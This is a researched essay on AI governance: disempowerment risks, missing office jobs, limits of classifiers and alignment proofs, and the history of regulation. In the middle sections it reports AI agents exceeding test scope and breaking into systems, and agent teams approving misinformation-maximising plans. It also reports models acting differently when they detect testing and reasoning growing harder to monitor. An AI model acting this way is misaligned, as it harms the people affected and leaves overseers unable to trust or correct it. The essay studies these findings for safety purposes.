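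This premise is a matter of degree. If AI did half of today's work, institutions would still need people for the other half, and those people could still strike, quit or refuse orders. The extreme conclusion requires AI to replace nearly all human work, including physical work, and to keep improving until it can. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, identifies uninterrupted progress as an assumption that such accounts share. After the advances of 2026, that assumption looks safe for the next few years, but less so for the decades that full replacement might take.

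Good early results wouldn't refute the premise either. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during the first part of the transition, then collapse before automation is complete. The model could be right, but such a pattern makes it hard to tell in advance whether a country is on the dangerous path.

### Competition to hand over decisions

Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human supervision to lose business to firms that don't. AI could make many decisions faster and better than people, and a firm can copy it for the price of more computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers must also pay payroll taxes and minimum wages for people but not for AI.

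A small example with invented profits shows how this pressure works. Two firms must each decide whether to keep having people review their AI's decisions.

| | Firm B keeps review | Firm B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps review | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 3, B gets 8 |
| Firm A drops review | A gets 8, B gets 3 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

A does better by dropping review whatever B does, gaining 2 if B keeps review and 1 if B drops it. The same is true of B, so both drop review and get 4 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had kept it. Neither manager has made a mistake, and replacing either with someone equally keen on profit would not change the outcome.

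A fine of more than 2 for dropping review reverses the result. With a fine of 3, a firm that drops review gets 5 instead of 6 if its competitor keeps it, and 1 instead of 3 if its competitor drops it. Both firms therefore keep review and neither pays the fine, so both have reason to welcome it. A fine of 1.5 would be too small, because a firm would still gain by dropping review if its competitor kept it (6.5 instead of 6). It would lose by dropping review if its competitor had already done so (2.5 instead of 3), so probably only one firm would drop it.

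Now suppose B is in a country that the regulator can't reach. B drops review whatever A does. A still faces the fine of 3, so it keeps review and gets 3, because dropping review would leave it with 1. B gets 8. Without the fine, both would have dropped review and got 4 each. The rule has therefore preserved review at A, but it has reduced A's profit by 1 and doubled B's. If B uses the money to expand, a growing share of the market will have no human review, and A will have a good argument for repealing the rule.

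Kulveit and colleagues fear the same outcome among countries. If only some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, those whose citizens have the least influence may end up with the most powerful economies. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that no authority above national governments could impose an equivalent fine on all of them.

If B sells to customers in A's country, the regulator's one good option is to charge B more than 2 for selling there without review. B will then keep review as well. However, B would leave that market rather than pay more than it earns there, so the method works best for large markets.

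The firms might also restrain each other. Suppose they compete every year, and each will drop review permanently if the other does. A firm that drops review then gains 2 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year, so it does better to keep review if it values each year's profit at least half as much as the previous year's. This works only if each firm can see what the other is doing, which is realistic for two firms but much less so for two hundred.

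The example also assumes that review costs a firm more than it saves. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that poor control is usually bad business, a careless firm's errors might cost it 3, which would have the same effect as the fine. But that cost may fall on other people, or come only after the careful firms have lost their customers.

### Whether the loss would reinforce itself

Kulveit and colleagues argue that harm can spread through the same connections that might let governments restrain companies and voters restrain governments. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to influence the law and public attitudes, and companies that profit from replacing people with AI could do the same.

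A remedy can also create a new weakness. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. This prevents poverty, but the state no longer needs its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because people's security now depends entirely on the state's willingness to keep serving them.

Pensioners are a partial counterexample. Many live on state payments and do little paid work, yet politicians take great care not to offend them because they vote. But pensioners are a minority, and the working majority expects to join them one day, so nobody knows how well votes would protect a whole population that had stopped working. Kulveit and colleagues also think elections could continue but give voters much less influence, if officials relied on AI to write and apply laws too complex for voters to follow.

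Citizens could own shares in AI companies instead of depending on the state, but Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that ownership is a weak protection during rapid growth. England's landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This is a fair warning that owners can lose relative power, though most of the aristocrats stayed rich.

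Kulveit and colleagues distinguish "relative" disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever but have a shrinking say in what the economy produces and what governments do, from "absolute" disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Only the absolute form threatens survival. The argument for expecting the relative form is considerably stronger, since that form requires only that much of the work and decision-making shift to AI. The absolute form also requires governments to let their citizens go without necessities in a very rich economy, and to keep doing so after everyone can see the deprivation.

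### Serious, or existential?

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI's systemic risks are extremely serious but consider them "unlikely to be existential". These risks include massive job losses in particular occupations, growing inequality, concentrated power and the decline of the free press. If AI is normal technology, they say, such risks are far more important than catastrophic misalignment, because they arise from people and organisations using AI to advance their own interests. They distinguish their concern, which is "simply about the current path of capitalism", from Kasirzadeh's, which relies heavily on cyberattackers and other hostile actors.

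Their precedent is the Industrial Revolution, which brought harsh working conditions, exploitation and inequality, and provoked socialism in response. Industrial societies eventually improved conditions, but workers could demand better terms partly because factories stopped when they walked out. If AI ran the factories, a strike would not stop them, so the precedent is reassuring only if the second premise is false or only partly true. AI has so far replaced only some human work, so Narayanan and Kapoor's judgement fits the present evidence better, but it could become outdated.

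Kasirzadeh answers a similar objection, that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become a global one. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads, but economies and supply chains largely recovered, so it is poor evidence that the damage would be irreversible.

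Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They argue that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough, because those designers would still be competing with one another. They consider most limits on AI's influence to be stopgaps, and argue that the more profit these limits cost companies, the more reason companies will have to evade them.

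### A test case: 1.5 million missing office jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the trend of 2005 to 2019 had continued (Irwin and Brown, *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that the gap came from employers hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs. They think AI may be partly to blame, along with higher interest rates and the reversal of the pandemic hiring boom.

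The estimate depends heavily on the trend line. If white-collar employment would in any case have grown half a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019, the expected figure would be about 32.2 million and the gap only about 350,000. The estimate also depends on which jobs are counted. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist, Gad Levanon, examines five office-based industries that produce over 40% of national output. Levanon says the right comparison is with what employment would have been without generative AI. Nobody can observe that level, so every such figure is partly a judgement.

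People foresaw harm of this general kind. In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe listed the replacement of workers among the possible structural effects of AI. In May 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Neither forecast gave officials a reliable idea of how many jobs would disappear by 2026 or in which occupations. An employer who decided not to replace a departing junior analyst could foresee even less, because they could not know how many others were doing the same.

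Attributing the missing jobs to AI is harder. The best evidence for a link comes from payroll records analysed in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed work, while employment of experienced workers stayed stable. The fall was concentrated in occupations where AI does the work instead of helping people do it. The analysis controls for shocks that affect a whole firm, so higher interest rates don't easily explain the fall. But a relative fall among young workers is not enough to determine how many of the 1.5 million jobs AI accounts for.

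Job advertisements show a similar but less clear pattern. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while that share barely changed across the wider economy. Some of those industries may also have hired too many people during the pandemic.

Other evidence suggests causes besides AI. The decline in the main office-based industries began long before AI threatened widespread job losses, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). Two papers covered by Axios Macro (2026) suggest that remote work is causing young workers' difficulties. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that their result held when they excluded jobs that people can do remotely, so remote work is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. AI has probably reduced junior hiring in some occupations,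 but nobody has shown that it caused most of the gap.

Even if we knew how many of the missing jobs AI accounted for, the problem of many hands would remain. Suppose the figure were 500,000, spread across 100,000 employers. Each would have left five posts unfilled on average. By Thompson's standard, each employer willingly contributed a little to the total, but none chose that total or could have prevented it. The victims are just as hard to identify, because a graduate can't know which jobs would otherwise have existed, and so has nobody to sue. Legislators and officials who know the total and have the power to respond are better candidates for responsibility, since their failure to act affects all of it.

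Governments' ability to manage the harm depends less on its cause. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes this kind of gradual loss as having no single responsible system or defining event, and concludes that much of the work must happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and meets people's economic needs. Gene Sperling, an adviser to three Democratic presidents, wants governments to spend revenue from AI's productivity gains on creating jobs in care, education and public services. He prefers this to cash payments because workers can demand better pay and conditions when the job market is tight. His proposal would also avoid part of the burden-shifting that worries Kulveit and colleagues, since people would keep earning money through work that others need. It would help people without jobs whether AI, interest rates or remote work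 had caused the job shortage.

Training is a harder problem. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US warn that young workers could miss the experience they need to advance. An employer who trains juniors pays for it now and may lose them to a competitor later, so each firm has a reason to leave training to others, much as each firm in the earlier example had a reason to drop review. Kulveit and colleagues predict that firms and individuals will stop investing in skills they expect AI to have soon, which could make this worse. A government could subsidise junior posts, but it would also pay for some that employers would have created anyway.

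The scale of job loss is manageable so far. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) notes that the jobs most under threat are a small share of total employment, and that large sectors have shrunk before while the labour market stayed healthy. Overall, the economy has gained about 3.7 million jobs since April 2023. American employers as a whole don't yet need fewer people, so the missing jobs are weak evidence for gradual disempowerment.

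A lasting fall in labour's share of national output, which has been around 60% for a century, would be stronger evidence. Kulveit and colleagues propose that statisticians also measure the share that goes to AI, separately from labour and other capital, and track how many major company decisions AI makes. Kasirzadeh wants a network of public bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do. At present, even the 1.5 million estimate comes from two private organisations, and no public body is responsible for deciding how large the gap must become before somebody acts.

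## What technical measures can and cannot do

Those graduates would still have been without jobs whatever changes were made to the AI models. People who call technical work the main lever are mostly thinking of misuse and loss of control, where a better model, or better software around it, might stop the harm at its source. Critics of this view have some good arguments even about those harms.

### Marketing or phishing?

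Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a model can recognise misuse. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they imagine a phishing attacker who has AI search public profiles, choose employees to target and write each of them a persuasive email. None of these requests is malicious by itself. Only the attacker's own software connects them, so a model asked for a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for marketing or phishing. An email provider has more evidence, such as a sender's address that is only a day old or a link to a fake login page. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences to be downstream of the model.

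*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, a November 2026 paper by Gerrit Großmann of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, cites a mathematical version of this argument. Mattsson and colleagues modelled an AI adviser that can't tell honest users from malicious ones. They showed that any advice that fully helps the honest user also helps the malicious one.

The developer has to weigh the harm criminals would do against the benefit to honest users. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from a criminal. Refusing all 1,000 is worthwhile only if the criminal would do more than 999 times as much harm as each honest user would gain. Requests for persuasive emails will rarely meet that standard. Requests for detailed help with making a virus more contagious easily do, since few people need that help and the harm could run to millions of deaths. The context argument is therefore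 strong for phishing and much weaker for biological weapons.

Anthropic screens for biological weapons with classifiers, programs that check what users ask and what the model answers. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says it has "seen and blocked potential attempts" to misuse its models for bioweapons. That is some evidence that the screening catches people, but it doesn't show how many attempts got through.

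Anthropic has also tested its classifiers by attacking them. It pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are ways round its safeguards, and hundreds have taken part. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal, set in February 2026, of building an internal method that would find at least as much as all these participants combined. The company compared an automated system with the bounties it ran against its biological-weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September, and declared the goal met in October, almost three months early. The result is encouraging about how fast Anthropic can find jailbreaks, but it doesn't measure how many remain.

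Even good classifiers work only when they are switched on. Anthropic disclosed in August that its classifier coverage had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's report on ai.rud.is. No advance in classifier design would have fixed that, because someone had to check the coverage.

Safeguards also depend on the developer being the one who runs the model. Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model, and Großmann cites Dev and colleagues (2026), who found that removing such models' safety training was relatively easy compared with increasing their capabilities in biology. A determined attacker can therefore use a weaker model without safeguards instead of a stronger one with them. How much protection the stronger model's safeguards provide depends on how far open models lag behind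 it.

A developer can look at everything an account has asked for over several weeks, which is context that Narayanan and Kapoor's example leaves out. A user who asks for 300 employee profiles and then 300 persuasive emails looks different from a marketer. Attackers can respond by spreading their requests over several accounts or several companies' models, and Großmann cites work by Glukhov and colleagues in which individually safe answers add up to harmful information. Watching accounts is useful because it makes misuse slower and harder, but it won't replace spam filters.

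### What nobody can prove about a model

Großmann argues more broadly that alignment is not a problem researchers can solve once and then leave behind. His first reason is that people's values, which AI is supposed to be aligned with, differ, conflict and change over time, partly under the influence of AI itself. Judging a system by its results doesn't avoid the difficulty. Suppose an AI in 2000 had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its developers would have been delighted, but if transformers later caused a disaster, someone who judged alignment by consequences would have to say that the system had been misaligned all along.

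This is a fair warning about the word "alignment", but it matters less for the worst harms. A developer doesn't need a theory of human values to decide that an agent must not break into another company's servers. Großmann replies that people can't always identify catastrophic risks in advance, since small effects can build on each other in a complex society. That is true of the gradual harms in the previous section, but less so of an agent that steals passwords.

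His second claim is that even with a fixed target, nobody can certify that a complex system will meet it throughout open-ended use. He bases this partly on computer science.

A problem is *undecidable* if no procedure can give the right yes-or-no answer in every case, however long it runs. The standard example is whether a given computer program will ever stop. This is easy to answer for a program that prints one word and ends, but no single method works for all programs.

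A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows a quick method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem, but being NP-hard doesn't by itself mean that the time has to grow exponentially.

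Großmann reports proofs by Agarwal (2026) that apply these ideas to alignment. The proofs concern deciding whether a system has some non-trivial alignment property on every possible input. This is NP-hard for feed-forward networks, in which information passes once from input to output, and undecidable for systems that could run any program given enough memory. Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) similarly proved that, for sufficiently expressive systems, no monitoring procedure can always decide whether an action will cause harm.

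Großmann acknowledges that these are worst-case results. They rule out a method that works on every system but leave open whether one could work on a particular system. School timetabling, for example, is NP-hard in general, yet schools produce timetables every year. Real computers also have limited memory, so strict undecidability doesn't apply to them, although checking every state of a large one would be infeasible.

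Engineers can also build systems that are easier to check. Probably no one can prove that a model will never try to send data outside. It is much easier to prove that the machine it runs on has no outside connection, though the agents that reached Hugging Face got out through a connection OpenAI had overlooked. A proposal called Guaranteed Safe AI takes this further by combining a model of the world, a precise statement of what counts as safe, and a program that verifies the one against the other. Großmann objects that such a guarantee is only as reliable as the model of the world, which is a serious problem for an agent that browses the internet but a small one for an agent that controls a pump.

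Without a proof, developers have to rely on statistics. If a model completes *n* independent trials without a disaster, a tester can be 95% confident that its true disaster rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in 10 million therefore takes about 30 million clean trials. A model that passed this test could still cause up to 100 disasters a day if people gave it a billion tasks daily. Großmann argues more generally that near-perfect alignment may not be good enough at scale.

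The 30 million clean trials are useful only if the model behaves the same way outside them. Regulators also rely on trials rather than proof when they approve medicines, knowing that some patients will react badly, but a model, unlike a drug, may act differently because it is being tested. Großmann cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) in which models trained on descriptions of safety tests refused harmful requests more often in such tests.

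The formal results undermine technical work less than the paper's title implies. They rule out a certificate of complete safety, which MIRI arguably needs for a superintelligence but hardly anyone expects for current products.

### Aligned agents in a misaligned organisation

Großmann's third claim is that aligning each AI system wouldn't be enough, because alignment doesn't "compose", meaning that systems that behave well individually can behave badly together. The most detailed evidence comes from Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. Most of them work at Anthropic, and their main experiments used the company's models.

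Researchers compared a single agent with a team of agents running on the same model. In ten of the twelve tasks, the AI acted as a consultancy and wrote a business proposal. Each scenario was based on a real case in which a US federal agency had punished a company. In one, the AI advised a regional bank on how to grow its profits. That scenario was based on the lender Countrywide, which had increased its profits through discriminatory lending and paid $335 million as a result. The team had managers, specialists and interns who emailed one another. The single agent received the same list of roles and instructions to imagine their discussion before writing.

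The other two tasks involved writing software. One program recommended news articles from a set in which false stories drew more views. The other decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. Both tasks were designed so that no program could achieve both the best business result and the best ethical result.

An AI grader scored the proposals for business value and for ethics, meaning how well they followed the principles that Anthropic trains its models on. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher than single agents on business value but much lower on ethics, by an average of 2.92 points on a seven-point scale. Part of the ethics gap arose because single agents more often refused the job, which earned a perfect ethics score. With all refusals excluded, the gap was still 2.27 points.

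Cautious wording can fool AI graders, so Shen and colleagues also had people rate 74 of the proposals by what would happen if someone carried them out. On a scale from 0 to 1, the human raters gave single agents 0.72 and teams 0.38, while the AI grader gave them 0.85 and 0.42. The gap was somewhat smaller in the human ratings, but still large.

The transcripts suggest how the gap arose. A manager split the job into pieces, and any ethical limit missing from the description of a piece was lost. Agents with a narrow task, such as financial projections, contributed without raising concerns. Agents with a broad role did raise concerns, but other agents often ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, an agent that had written a more balanced program approved another agent's plan to maximise misinformation. Adding reviewers of this sort didn't close the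 gap.

This is the problem of many hands again, with software in place of officials. But further experiments by Shen and colleagues make the result less discouraging. The researchers repeated the tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and measured how far the team's ethics score was below the single agent's, again on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
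| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

In two of the three settings, a better model nearly eliminated the problem. In the third, the news task, the newer model made single agents and teams more careful by the same amount, so the gap between them did not change. Shen and colleagues found no general gap for two OpenAI models, though one scored low on ethics even when working alone and the other had trouble following the teamwork instructions.

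The experiment shows that a developer can't test one agent and assume the result holds for fifty, which is a reason to do more technical work on teams of agents as well as on individual models. It doesn't quite show that aligned agents form misaligned groups, because the single agents weren't perfectly aligned. Großmann admits this about all the studies he cites.

Großmann's claim is harder to answer for interactions between AI systems and institutions. Many public authorities rely on the fact that sending them hundreds of comments or applications takes money and staff, but AI makes it cheap. Even if each comment is lawful, honest and exactly what the user wanted, the authority may be unable to handle them all. In predictive policing, when a program sends more officers to one district, they record more crime there, which leads the program to send still more officers. Ensign and colleagues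 (2018) showed that this feedback loop can escalate out of control even when the police record crime accurately wherever they go. Developers could train models to consider such effects, but a model answering one request has no information about the other 10,000, so the context problem arises again.

### How much of today's safety comes from safeguards

If technical measures were already the main lever, they should explain why AI has not yet caused a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk that its models' misalignment will cause catastrophic harm. The assessment rests on separate claims about what the models can do, how well they are aligned, and whether safeguards would stop them. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has missed. If they did, it thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely"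 to prevent a catastrophe. The company raised its overall rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is).

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low in July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

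METR describes the review as relatively lightweight. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. The public has little reassurance beyond this kind of agreement under these terms.

Limited capability lowers the risk from AI models, but it is not a deliberate safety measure, and developers are spending enormous sums to make models more capable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, a 20% chance that a capable model would try, and a 50% chance that safeguards would then fail. The overall risk is 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1%. If the chance that the model is capable rises to 50% and nothing else changes, the risk becomes 5%. Alignment and safeguards together would have to become 50 times as effective to bring it back to 0.1%.

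Knowing when the first figure is rising would help, but Kinniment and colleagues warn that this is getting harder to measure. Anthropic's best tests of whether its models can automate research no longer distinguish between strong models, because the models score near the top. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. With much better access in the autumn, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This uncertainty makes the threshold less useful as a warning.

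Evidence on alignment training is mixed. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who posts as evhub, judged most current models "pretty well aligned" but was very worried about future ones. A test the following summer gave some grounds for that worry. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. Testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the model's cyber safeguards, so alignment training had to keep the model within the test's scope by itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, about one in five, the model went beyond that scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. The rate for customers could be much lower, since OpenAI found that ordinary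 product settings cut such behaviour more than a hundredfold.

Developers also monitor models by reading the reasoning they write out, but they may be losing this ability. Google reported in October 2026 that a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during training. The penalty made the model mention its shortcuts less often but did not clearly make it take fewer. Models can also come to write out less of their reasoning without such an accident. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

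Lindsey's team at Anthropic works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The team used to aim for a full account of a model's mechanisms, which has proved difficult, and now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. Turning a model's internal activity into readable text is going better, and Anthropic already bases some of the monitors it uses on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

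### Evidence that only technical work can supply

These tools can also be used to find out what a model is like before anyone relies on it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. Inside a model, information takes the form of long lists of numbers. One copy of the model learns to describe such a list in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the numbers from the words alone. Both copies receive a higher reward when the rebuilt list is closer to the original, so the description has to carry information about the original.

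Anthropic used the tool to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it knew it was being tested, although it had not written this. Other methods supported the finding. The 30 million clean trials are poor evidence if the model could tell they were tests. The tool's explanations may be fluent but wrong, because its training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful description.

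No law or board of directors could have produced that finding. A regulator can forbid the release of a model that behaves well only when observed, but someone must first detect that it behaves differently when unobserved. A court deciding liability after an agent broke into a system likewise needs an explanation of why the agent did it.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that nobody has yet settled how to measure whether increasingly powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has improved the model or taught it to do well on the tests. She worries that it is premature to talk of auditors "verifying" safety when companies make so few claims that anyone could check.

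Anthropic's search for its own incidents shows both what technical work can do and how it can go wrong. An AI agent first searched about 141,000 records of security tests and found three of Claude's four break-ins. The fourth was in a set of tests that the search had missed, which staff discovered in August while preparing records to show METR. A second, wider search covered about 481 million records. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, Claude reviewed those, and the company found nothing else as severe, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). No team of human inspectors could have read so much, but using Claude to look for Claude's misconduct risks shared blind spots.

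## What institutions can and cannot do

Anthropic decided for itself which records to search for break-ins and how much to publish about them. A regulator who wanted to know how often AI agents break into other people's systems would mostly have to rely on decisions like that one. This is awkward for the view that laws, regulators, courts and ordinary management can handle the decisions from which harm arises. An institution can do that only if it meets four conditions:

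1. It can see the problem, because someone reports it or because it can look for itself.
2. It can attribute the harm to a particular product, firm or decision.
3. It can act in time, meaning before the harm occurs or at least before it grows much larger.
4. It has the authority to act and the will to use it.

### Steamboats, meat and aircraft

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a race to cut corners on safety "goes away" once regulation makes companies bear the cost. Their examples include steamboats, meatpacking and aviation.

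Effective regulation of steamboats took decades. Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat in 1807, and the first deadly boiler explosion followed in 1816, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. After a boiler exploded in New York Harbor in 1824, the House of Representatives discussed a law but passed nothing. Alabama and several other states passed their own laws, but these applied only within their borders. Congress acted in 1838, after the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed at least 150 people, but it didn't pass an effective law until 1852, 36 years after the first deaths. One estimate puts the number killed between 1816 and 1848 at 3,270.

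Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, used new data on explosions and traffic on the western rivers to test the effects of the two laws. They found no measurable effect from the 1838 law. Boat owners paid the inspectors $5 a visit, and the law gave no criteria for an inspection, so many inspections were careless or fraudulent. The law also treated any explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence, but few people sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages.

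The 1852 steamboat law did work. It required federal inspectors to test each boiler every year at one and a half times its working pressure, and it allowed them to license engineers and pilots. It also barred passenger steamboats from receiving their papers until they complied, so an unsafe boat could lose its right to carry passengers.

Even so, boilers had been getting safer for decades without effective regulation. Between 1825 and 1852, explosions per million person-miles fell by about nine tenths. But person-miles travelled by steamboat grew about 40-fold, so the number of explosions rose from about 4 a year to about 16. In 1853 it dropped to about 5. Langlois and colleagues estimate that the rate was 77% lower in 1853 than it would have been on the old trend, but only 42% lower in 1860, so the law partly brought forward an improvement that was coming anyway. AI incidents could likewise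 become more common as use grows, even as each task becomes safer.

The death tolls are less reliable than the trend. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* reports more than 700 deaths in the eight months before the law. Data from Langlois and colleagues imply about 240 deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852, so the larger figure either includes many deaths elsewhere or is too high.

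Ignorance caused some of the delay. Many steamboat men believed that a boiler burst only when the pressure rose suddenly. In 1830 the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to investigate. Its researchers blew up boilers in a quarry and showed that a slow rise was just as deadly. The findings reached few engineers until the government distributed long extracts in 1849. Langlois and colleagues suggest that this research may have done more for safety than the regulations. They also think visual inspections were nearly useless without the pressure test, so the governance measure that finally worked depended on a technical one.

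The meatpacking law came much faster. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* (1906) described both filthy meat and brutal working conditions in Chicago, and Congress passed a meat inspection law within months. The law protected consumers but did almost nothing for the workers, so the will to act depended on who was at risk. Federal aviation regulation began in 1926, 23 years after the first powered flight, and the industry had asked for it. Narayanan and Kapoor say regulators now hold AI in aircraft to the existing safety standards because they can penalise companies that fall short.

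### Self-driving cars and social media

Narayanan and Kapoor's main recent example of success is self-driving cars. Of the companies they compare, Waymo expanded most cautiously and has the best safety record. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe poor safety helped cause these commercial failures. Tesla faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny when they wrote but was still in business, so its case is unresolved.

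Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. Critics blame these algorithms for many social ills, TikTok has pushed its competitors to rely on them more, and regulators have been slow to respond. Their main explanation is that harm from these algorithms is harder to trace. After a car crash, it is fairly easy to establish whether the product failed, and the company's reputation suffers at once. But it is very hard to tell whether a news feed contributed to a teenager's depression, and researchers still disagree. They add that society has had over a century to develop expectations about transport safety. In the early decades of the car, people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility.

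Attribution probably explains much of the difference between cars and social media, but it can't fully explain when institutions succeed. Everyone knew which steamboat had exploded, and the 1838 law even presumed that the owner was to blame. But before 1852, steamboat inspectors lacked the power to keep a dangerous boat off the river.

Regulators of self-driving cars had the power to stop companies from operating from the start, because companies needed permits. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits about three weeks later. It also said that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, so even a regulator with this power partly depended on the company to learn what had happened.

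Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. A break-in by an AI agent is like a car crash, in that its cause can be traced if someone has kept the logs. The 1.5 million missing office jobs are more like the effects of social media, since economists disagree about how many of them AI accounts for.

### Washington withdraws two models

In 2026 the American government showed that it could act on AI within months. Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, in April, and President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the order gave national security officials until 1 August to develop a process for deciding which models to cover, and to set up a voluntary scheme that would give the government access to those models 30 days before release. The order explicitly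 does not create mandatory licensing.

Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and its publicly available version, Fable. The Brennan Center (2026) called the measure a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable. Anthropic had to withdraw both models, which returned on 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. OpenAI launched the model more widely only after officials approved the launch in July.

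The progressive Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing, although Congress never explicitly authorised it. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reaches much the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026). Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* treats the order as part of a wider pattern of presidential discretion that bypasses ordinary rulemaking.

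Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials finished the framework for the voluntary scheme by the deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still secret in September. The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages, which Marcus (2026) thought revealed very little (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know, among other things, which models the framework covers.

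The government saw a problem and acted quickly, though only after Fable was on sale. Its authority was the weak point, because officials had to stretch export controls, which exist to keep technology from foreigners, to take a model away from everyone.

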